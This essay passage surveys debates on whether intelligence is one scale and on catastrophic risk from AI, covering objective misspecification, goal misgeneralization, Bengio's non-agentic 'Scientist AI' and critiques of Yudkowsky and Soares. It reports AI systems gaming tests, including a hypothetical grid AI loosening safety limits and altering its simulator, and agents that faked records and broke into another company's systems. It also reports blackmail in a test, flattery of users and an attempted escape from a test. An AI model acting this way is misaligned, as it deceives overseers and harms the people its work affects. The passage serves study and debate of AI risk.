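Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", far above us at some tasks and below us at others, and sometimes both brilliant and absurdly wrong in the same field. Their main example is programs that recognise objects in photographs. These work under a huge range of conditions, but researchers can fool them by changing an image in ways that no person would notice. Later experiments showed that the programs were responding consistently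 to features of the image that people cannot see. The mistakes therefore came from an unfamiliar method, although some critics had taken them as evidence that the programs understood nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions too, so one silly error does not prove that a system is stupid.

### The brain in the octopus

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, took the argument further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He claimed that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would last more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.

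Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if all sequences of heads and tails of a given length are equally likely, then among those that begin with a thousand heads, exactly as many continue with tails as with heads. The thousand heads do not help predict the next toss, so no forecaster can do better than 50%.

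MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts the theorem and denies that it matters. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Its reply is that we don't live in a world where all sequences are equally likely. In ours, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again, and a method that learns from this has an advantage almost everywhere. The reply compares four ways of predicting a sequence of tosses:

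- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance. This is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, starts without an opinion. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails the chance is 5/6. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it copes equally well with a 7% coin.
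- A person can also see that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating. Laplace's rule would only ever arrive at a one-third chance of heads.
- Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer could carry out, considers every pattern that a program could generate and favours the simple ones. It would eventually learn any pattern that has a reasonably short program.

Each method does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before it, so one method can be more general than another even if nothing is perfectly general. Humans would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. But we have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, because enough of what we had learned on Earth still held there. MIRI concedes that the part of our brain that controls movement may be too specialised to adapt to an octopus's body. But people at a control desk could probably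 learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't fully restore a single scale of intelligence. The four predictors can be ranked because each can do nearly everything the previous one can, and more. Kelly's animals are not related in that way, since a horse doesn't have all of a squirrel's abilities plus others of its own.

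Chollet has moved towards the idea of generality. In 2019, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unknown tasks, and he built a set of puzzles to measure it. In a later interview with Fast Company Middle East about the newest version of that test, he said that "a human is generally intelligent". He may mean only that humans are general across the situations they meet, but MIRI was defending generality in that sense.

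### One number for every possible world

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reduces dozens of definitions of intelligence to one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expresses it mathematically.

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" in every round. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. They put no conditions on what goes on inside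 the agent, which could be a computer program or a human pushing buttons.

The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses an action after everything that has happened so far. Υ, a capital upsilon, is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) includes every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in it never exceeds 1.
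- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Suppose that a correct guess in the coin game pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses "one" can expect 0.5 in total, and an agent that always guesses "none" can expect 0.25.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. A world with simple rules has a small K.
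- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. If the shortest program has 10 bits, the weight is 1/1,024. If it has 20 bits, the weight is about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify favoring the simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

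*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their idea of tying intelligence to success in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Simplicity may be a reason to believe a theory, but it is hardly a reason to care more about a task, and most places where we'd want a machine to be competent, such as a hospital, are complicated. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) shows that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity K of 100 bits or less, about the size of a dozen characters of ordinary text, even though almost all environments have a higher K.

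An agent's score also cannot be calculated exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore proposed an approximation to use as a test.

The most damaging objection is that K depends on which computer, or "reference machine", we use to measure the length of programs. A program that takes ten lines in one programming language may take two hundred in another. The reference machine can be any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program, and there are infinitely many of them. Mathematicians often ignore the choice because changing the machine never alters K by more than a fixed number of bits. But K is in the exponent in this formula, so a change of 30 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a billion.

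Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button", can score very close to the highest possible intelligence if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. The machine for the left-button rule gives enormous weight to one world, in which everything goes on as usual while the agent keeps pressing left, but the agent never gets a reward again once it presses anything else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the top score, can end up close to the bottom. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

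Researchers have tried to say which machines are sensible, so that such a rigged one could be ruled out, but Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight. The formula does show that someone can define intelligence precisely without mentioning humans or consciousness. But anyone who uses it to rank an AI against a person must first choose the weights, and the critics said no one could do that without being arbitrary.

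### Three tests

An invented example shows when the weights matter. A human and two AI systems take tests in mathematics, programming and negotiation, each marked out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 61 |
| System B | 90 | 85 | 88 | 87.7 | 87.8 |

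If the three tests count equally, system A beats the human by 75 to 70. If negotiation counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the human wins by 74 to 61. The human overtakes system A once negotiation counts for more than about 41%, with the rest split equally between mathematics and programming. The marks alone don't determine how much negotiation should count. A software company and a foreign ministry would choose different weights, and both could be right about what they need.

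System B scores 20 marks higher than the human in mathematics, 25 higher in programming and 8 higher in negotiation, so its average will be at least 8 marks higher whatever weights we give the tests. This comparison holds even if ten marks in mathematics aren't worth as much as ten in negotiation, because we only compare marks within each test. We can therefore say that system B is better than the human at these tasks without a single scale of intelligence.

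We still can't rank all three. System A scores five marks higher than system B in both mathematics and programming, so someone who cares very little about negotiation would rank A first.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to make the same point against Kelly. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, which are separate skills. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better than the post's author, because each of them beats him at every skill. On this view, Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The post predicts that machines will overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another.

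### Chimpanzees, and who sets the tests

Russell agrees that some comparisons are meaningless, such as AlphaGo against the Google search engine. He also agrees that a machine could be like system B and beat us on every dimension that matters. But he thinks Kelly's argument fails even if no machine does. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. If one such advantage makes the comparison meaningless, then we can't say humans are smarter than chimpanzees, but that wouldn't protect chimpanzees from us.

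Kelly could accept this and say that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees overall, but have a few particular abilities, such as language, that happened to give us control over their forests. People would still have to worry about a machine that surpasses us in those abilities. Russell's example therefore shows that the lack of a single scale of intelligence wouldn't protect us, though it doesn't prove that such a scale exists.

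The critics have a better answer, which is to question the choice of tests. System B wins on mathematics, programming and negotiation. Add a fourth test, in folding laundry or calming a frightened toddler, and it may score only 15 marks and no longer win on every test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that there will always be such a test as long as AI systems are built so differently from us, even if machines become extremely good at the things graduate students and professors pride themselves on. They add that humans would also do badly on a fair list of tests, since we can't detect electric fields in water or dodge a ball while hovering in the air. A reader of the CITP post raised a related doubt about the baseball example, saying that everyone knows what a centre fielder has to do, but people don't agree on which skills make up intelligence.

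The objection seems right about ranking minds in general, but it is much weaker against the fear, because a machine could be dangerous without being able to fold laundry. Bostrom's definition is limited to domains "of interest", and the domains of interest here are those that affect whether people would stay in control, such as planning, persuasion, programming and engineering. To reassure us, a critic would have to show that machines will stay behind people in at least one of these domains.

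But people who are afraid also have to say more than that the machine will be smarter than us. They have to name the abilities they have in mind and explain how those abilities would give a machine power over people.

### Many benchmarks, one number

How much a single number leaves out depends partly on whether abilities rise and fall together, which is a question of fact. If they don't, the number will be nearly useless. The best-known attempt at such a number for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculates it from results on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

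Epoch combines benchmark scores using a method developed for human exams. A simple average wouldn't work, because different models have taken different tests, and 40% on a very hard test may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D, and another, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where e is about 2.718. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible.

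On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 167 about 85%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship model at 167. That number is 11% higher than GPT-5's, but it doesn't mean the model is 11% more intelligent, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a day at 10.

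AI models that do better on one benchmark mostly do better on the others, so a single capability number can predict a model's scores on many different tests. No such number would work if AI abilities were as unrelated as Kelly's picture suggests. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores and called the common factor *g*. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) compares the dispute over AI to the long argument about whether *g* is a real capacity or just a convenient summary of the scores.

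Still, the index compares AI models only with one another. They have similar designs and learn from much the same text, and the companies that build them try to do well on the same benchmarks, so we would expect their results to correlate. That correlation doesn't show that the same scale would fit a human, or a machine with a quite different design. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests. In people, skill at the puzzles may go with wider abilities, but an AI system can score above average without them.

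Even among language models, a single score doesn't capture all the differences in ability. In 2025, after accounting for general capability, Epoch's analysts found a second pattern. Some models were better at working as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. The analysts named this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most clearly.

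Results in 2026 have been more strikingly uneven. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test, puts a system into simple video games without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%, even though the models could already write complicated software. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that the models relied on memorised material and failed at games they had never seen.

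Six months later the gap had narrowed a great deal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it. With other software, which included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its notes on the game so far, it scored 99.9%. So even on one test, the result depends on how much help a system is allowed. The new scores also undercut the argument of people who had pointed to ARC-AGI-3 as proof that AI lacked something essential.

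Uneven abilities also don't make an AI safe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system", which has superhuman abilities and serious gaps. Schneider warns that people who wait for a machine that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard, because AI could skip that stage. OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 fit the description. They were badly wrong about how their answers would be scored, and someone who saw only their mistakes would have thought them harmless, but they were skilled enough to break into another company's systems.

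### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two of them philosophers, argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises their case. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say we can start from clear cases, since humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. They argue that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than today's language models provide.

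Philosophers who commented on the site were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but dismiss tasks that need a body as a sign of "anthropocentric bias". If humans set the standard, it is hard to see why moving about in the world shouldn't count. This is again a dispute over who chooses the tests. The claim is plausible if a system can take all the tests through a keyboard, but not, at least for now, if they include tasks in a kitchen or on a building site.

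Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A computer could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in an immense table that listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we infer intelligence from what people say, we rely on knowing that they are people who aren't secretly using a phone, and Maudlin thinks it is not prejudice to consider how a machine came about. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

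Maudlin says his table would be larger than the visible universe, but his point about mechanism also matters in practice. A table can answer only the questions that are in it. A real system's ability to handle a problem nobody foresaw depends on how it arrives at its answers, and we can't fully learn that from its past successes.

Kenny Easwaran raised a different problem, which is that the four assume humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody has it as too far removed from most discussion of AI, but Kelly defends that view, and Chollet defended it in 2017. Easwaran adds that Turing's proof of universality was about computation. One machine can imitate any other, but it may do so far more slowly, and speed is part of what we mean by intelligence. The best case he knows for universal intelligence is still Legg and Hutter's.

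Two months before the *Nature* commentary, the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) by Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at Georgia Tech. Its subtitle calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". According to a summary by Tess Malone, Mueller wants separate rules for separate uses of AI instead of one law for everything, with doctors regulating medical AI, for example. The argument of Oldenburg and colleagues would explain why scholars looking at the same systems called AGI a fact and an illusion within a few months. They argue that people who believe intelligence is a single capacity see rising scores as progress towards superintelligence, which they regard as the main danger, while people who believe in many capacities see improvement on particular tests and look for a different danger in each field.

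Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with taking the second view to its extreme. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent on its own terms, then desert ants, slime moulds and anything else that has survived are intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Mueller's remedy has a similar weakness. The same AI model may both give medical advice and write software, and a doctor is not well placed to judge whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.

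Some comparisons don't require settling whether intelligence is one scale. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calls one system more intelligent than another only within a particular field, and only if it does better on an agreed set of tasks with the same knowledge and computing budget. People still have to agree on the tasks, but a bank that wants to know whether an AI system is better than its staff at finding holes in its software can give both the same code and count the holes each finds.

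## The case that a capable machine could be dangerous without being a person

Researchers who worry about advanced AI can accept both objections. They can agree that nobody knows what it would be like to be a machine, and that intelligence is not one scale, because their argument uses neither idea. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers are building systems that pursue results competently, even when circumstances change.
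2. The results these systems pursue will differ from what people want.
3. Such systems will become able to prevail when people try to correct them or switch them off.
4. So people may lose control, which means that they could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

The list doesn't include a self or feelings. "Competently" means only what it means for a route planner that finds another way when a road is closed. But the conclusion needs all three premises, because a system that pursues the wrong result but stops when someone presses the off button is only a nuisance.

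The argument also relies on two claims from philosophy. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the reason for thinking that a cleverer machine wouldn't simply work out what we want and do it. The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. It is the usual reason for expecting machines to resist correction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support that expectation. The third premise also depends on how much intelligence helps a system win against people who oppose it.

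The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes a case even further from the film. In *Domination*, he expects that a system able to dominate us would feel nothing about humans, just as a tornado feels nothing about houses. He thinks it may well be "brutally stupid" and resemble an advertising network gone wrong more than a genius. He therefore isn't reassured when someone points out that AI systems have no desire to take over.

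The first premise is the least controversial, because companies already sell such systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains why developers want them. A developer can score a machine on its actions, such as how closely they match a human's, or on the outcome. Nobody can demonstrate how to cure every cancer, but a developer can reward a machine for doing it. Scoring outcomes lets the machine find methods that humans don't know, which also means that nobody has checked those methods in advance.

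### An objective that leaves something out

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. He got exactly what he asked for, but his wish left out most of what he cared about. Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem.

In an invented example, a factory has ten units of money to divide between output, x, and safety, y. The true value of a division to the factory's owners, workers and neighbours is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on one thing helps less than the unit before. At first the factory spends 2 on output and 8 on safety. The manager sees that output is too low and tells a machine to maximise x.

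| Output x (what the machine maximises) | Safety y | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to the even split, the machine does what the manager hoped, and a manager who judged it by these early results would be delighted with it. After that, every unit it moves does harm, though its score keeps rising at the same rate. At 8 and 2 the factory is no better off than at the start, and the harm then speeds up. Moving the last unit loses about six times as much value as moving the first one gained.

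The example does not show that the result must be a catastrophe, since 3.16 is still about three-quarters of the starting value. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on whether people can do without the thing left out. If the true value were √x multiplied by √y, the values at the same three steps would be 4, 5 and 0.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that has limited resources and an objective that mentions only some of the things people care about. It proves that if the machine settles on a final state, everything unmentioned ends up at its lowest possible level. Under fairly broad conditions, the machine will also make things worse than any outcome someone names, provided the neglected thing can fall far enough. The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement,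 variety and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four they reward.

They also show that people can avoid the damage by changing the objective as they go. A factory manager who checked the overall result after each unit would stop the machine at 5 and 5. This works in their model as long as the machine doesn't change the world too fast for people to react or make it harder for them to change its objective. So the mathematics supports the second premise of the argument much better than the third. It shows that an incomplete objective does serious damage when nobody can correct it, but not whether anybody could.

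Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable machine to make its objective safe. They imagine an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. Outages fall, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A system that acted at random would have been harmless, because it couldn't have written a change that the engineers would accept.

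Engineers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list. Their central result has the form

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

where D grows with the information it takes to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the best chance that a capable machine has of being able to bring about any particular outcome. An outcome here is a complete record of everything that happens to the software, so describing one might take terabytes. Any single outcome is also very likely to be out of reach, so the designer has to supply fallbacks. If p is one in a million, the designer needs to describe about a million safe outcomes.

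This result depends on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is tells the machine nothing about any other. People's preferences are more orderly than that. Anyone who knows that a blackout would be bad for people in Leeds can guess that it would be bad for people in Bradford too. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes and finds that grouping may help very little, because outcomes in the same group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But it still treats the groups as unrelated. A language model has also been trained on a vast amount of writing about what people value, which may include much of the information the theorem requires.

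Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". If designers limit a machine's capability by the right amount, even a poor objective can leave people better off than they were without the machine, just as the factory gained from the first three units. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. But the limited machine can't do the things that made people want a more capable one. The theorem also covers only machines that keep maximising a fixed objective. Companies usually train a model, freeze it and sell access to it, and the paper leaves open whether a frozen model is dangerous in the same way.

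### A goal that nobody chose

A machine given a perfect objective might still learn a different one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "goal misgeneralization". The system behaves as intended in training and testing but has picked up another goal, which shows only later. The paper uses "goal misspecification" for the Midas case, in which the objective itself was wrong.

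The best-known version of this worry is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Soares said in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each line and can find the faulty one. For a modern AI model, programmers write only the training process, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model does well on its data. They don't choose the numbers and mostly can't say what a given number does. When a model tries to escape from a test, there is no line of code for escaping that a programmer could delete. Soares said that when ChatGPT began to flatter its users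 too much, OpenAI first added an instruction asking it to stop, which largely didn't work.

Training can go wrong like this because the examples are ambiguous. Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* uses the example of a program that learns to recognise cats from photographs. A cartoon cat is a cat in one sense of the word but not in another. Both senses give the same answer for every photograph, so the program can't learn which one its makers meant, however many photographs it sees.

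Soares describes flattery in the same way. Suppose a chatbot learns from users' approval, and none of the people who rate its answers is close to a breakdown. Helping them and pleasing them then earn nearly the same ratings, and the chatbot may learn to please. Later it talks to someone who is losing touch with reality, and for the first time pleasing a user doesn't help him. Asked about such a person in general terms, it will answer that he needs sleep and shouldn't hear that he is the chosen one, but in the actual conversation it may encourage him anyway. Soares admits that the line between a badly chosen target and a missed one is blurry here, since the approval scores did favour flattery.

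Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to food that kept them alive. Once people could make any food they liked, the same taste led them to make Oreos. Natural selection also favoured people who left many descendants, but those descendants invented birth control. Someone observing early humans could have concluded either that they cared about having offspring or that they cared about other things that led to offspring. Both theories predicted the same behaviour until technology gave people more options. Soares therefore thinks we can infer very little from a chatbot's present helpfulness about what a much more capable successor would do.

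### Bengio's machine that only answers

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence for now. Bengio and colleagues also think the present course is dangerous, but they attribute the danger to agency and propose building powerful AI that is not an agent.

On one account, agency consists of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, and an AI is dangerous only if it has all three. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but can do almost nothing. A chess program has a goal in this sense, because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't prefer one event to another, so it has no goal.

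Their "Scientist AI" would be a scaled-up program of the last kind. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It might return 0.7 when asked whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. It would treat what people write as something to explain. A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things, whereas the Scientist AI would have to estimate separately how likely the sentence is to be true and why someone wrote it.

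The *Skeptic* essay warned that even a machine built to "just answer questions" might be dangerous. If its training rewarded users' approval, for example, it would have a reason to get more approval by any available means. Bengio and colleagues try to remove that reason by proposing a machine that would get no reward for anything that happened in the world. The theories and data would determine one correct probability for each question, so the machine couldn't choose an answer for its effects. It would also answer as though it didn't exist, so an election forecast, for example, couldn't take account of its own influence on voters. All this holds exactly only if training succeeds perfectly. A real network would come close at best, and their proposed research includes controlling the remaining errors.

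The larger doubt is that people could turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent. Someone could ask it what a skilled burglar would do next, have a simple program carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The two parts together would be an agent in the technical sense, even though neither is one alone. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest that a second copy of the system should check each question and answer and block any that are too likely to cause harm. They also say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

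They also propose having the Scientist AI watch over other companies' agents and veto dangerous actions. That seems more realistic than hoping nobody will build agents, although the Scientist AI would have to be at least as capable as the agents it watches. Commercial pressure is against them because, as the *Skeptic* essay points out, the better a machine's decisions become, the more its owner gains by no longer having a person approve each one. The proposal is a good answer to the fear that a machine would acquire goals by accident, but it does much less about people who deliberately give a machine goals to get work done.

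### Parables and evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers stories in place of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since critics tell them that their company's work will destroy the world, but their complaint is specific. In the chapter that ought to prove the book's central claim, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about a fictional AI called Mink, and find practically no research. One of the book's three parts is a story about another fictional AI, Sable.

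They also argue that no behavior could count against the theory, because its supporters take a chatbot's misbehavior as confirmation of its strange drives and dismiss its good behavior as training to look friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but they say nobody should believe it without some specific sign.

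Soares would answer that we should look at the odd cases, where the theories' predictions differ, such as the chatbot that encourages a delusion. That is reasonable, but if odd cases are evidence for strange drives, then finding fewer of them as models improve must be evidence against such drives. The theory is testable to that extent, and its supporters should say in advance how good a record would change their minds.

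The book's online appendix lists real cases, including models that cheated on programming tasks, blackmailed someone in a test or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human, so it can't show that AIs have alien motives. One reader of their essay answered that the danger doesn't depend on alien motives, because a single human who became superintelligent and kept ordinary selfish wishes would also be a disaster. The reader seems right about the numbered argument, whose second premise is only that the machine's results differ from what people want. But this answer doesn't support the book's stronger claim that everyone would die, which relies on the machine caring about nothing that we care about.

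The comparison with evolution is weaker than Soares suggests. Evolution can act on a brain only through the genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child, and children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest generally grow up to condemn it. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post by someone who fully expects advanced AI to kill us, also rejects the comparison, because evolution selects for survival and people mostly do try to survive. The post still reaches Soares's conclusion, by defining intelligence as the ability to get one's way despite opposition. That makes the third premise true by definition, but it doesn't help show whether anyone will build such a machine.

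Soares could give up the analogy and keep his main point. However finely training adjusts a network, it can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training example. Barnett and colleagues can reply that networks usually learn the intended goal. That is an empirical claim, and researchers can study it in present systems.

Other parts of the argument can also be tested. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a longer chain of premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches those premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The break-in at Hugging Face supports only part of the numbered argument. OpenAI's agents pursued good results on a test by means that nobody wanted, as the first two premises predict.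 They did not stop people from regaining control, so the incident does not support the third premise.

### Faults that engineers fix

Cars and aeroplanes became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. Barnett and colleagues think AI is becoming safer in the same way. GPT-5 follows instructions far better than its early predecessors did, and no one had to solve "alignment" as a whole to achieve this. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, agrees that alignment failures are ordinary engineering problems. He says the rate of catastrophic failures has fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but gives no figures. He also wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in an AI system. His confidence looks premature, because OpenAI's agents faked their records the next summer.

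Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence differs from cars because of a gap between "before" and "after". Engineers can test their ideas before the gap, while an AI is too weak to kill us, but after it, an AI that tried to kill us would succeed. They write that the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect AI to jump from being easy to switch off to being able to take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to simply switch off, but can't take over the world. AI systems will presumably also spend some time in that middle range, strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, and people will learn from the trouble. The Hugging Face incident is a fair example of the kind of warning they mean.

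A gradual rise would help, but a repair that works in a weaker system might still fail in a stronger one. In the electricity example, each repair blocks one trick, and a more capable system can find more tricks. The example also shows how AI can differ from a faulty brake, because the grid system altered the simulator, where the engineers would have looked for the fault. Something similar has happened with cars, but only because people designed it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Regulators took years to find out, even though the software wasn't becoming more capable in the meantime.

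Some early choices are also hard to undo. The *Skeptic* essay mentions the programming language C, whose designers chose a quick way to store text over a safer one. Programmers have been patching the resulting security holes ever since.

The engineering objection is strong against the claim that a wrong objective must end in disaster, but much weaker against the proposal to test for dangerous properties before each large increase in capability, which an engineer would want to do anyway.

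### Multiplying the doubts

The *Skeptic* essay credits Michael Shermer with the objection that the scenario requires several independent premises to all be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If someone gives each of four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With ten such premises, it is about 11%.

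*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis could be split into four claims that must all be true, including that present techniques can reach superintelligence and that the first lethal failure would be final. To be 95% sure of the thesis, a person would have to be almost 99% sure of each claim. Few of the claims in this dispute deserve that much confidence, which seriously weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

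The objection that the argument depends on many premises is weaker against people who make more modest claims about the risk. Carlsmith multiplied his probability estimates for each premise and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He warns that this method can mislead in either direction. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the answer down, but using only one or two can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also regards his estimates as lower bounds, since such a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true.

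The *Skeptic* essay makes a related reply, that several separate paths can lead to the same outcome. A machine can end up with the wrong goal because its makers stated the goal badly or because training produced a different one. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one would be 75%. This reply works for the second premise, but the argument still needs the third, because people lose control only if they also fail to stop the machine.

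## The case that the danger lies in many systems and in who controls them

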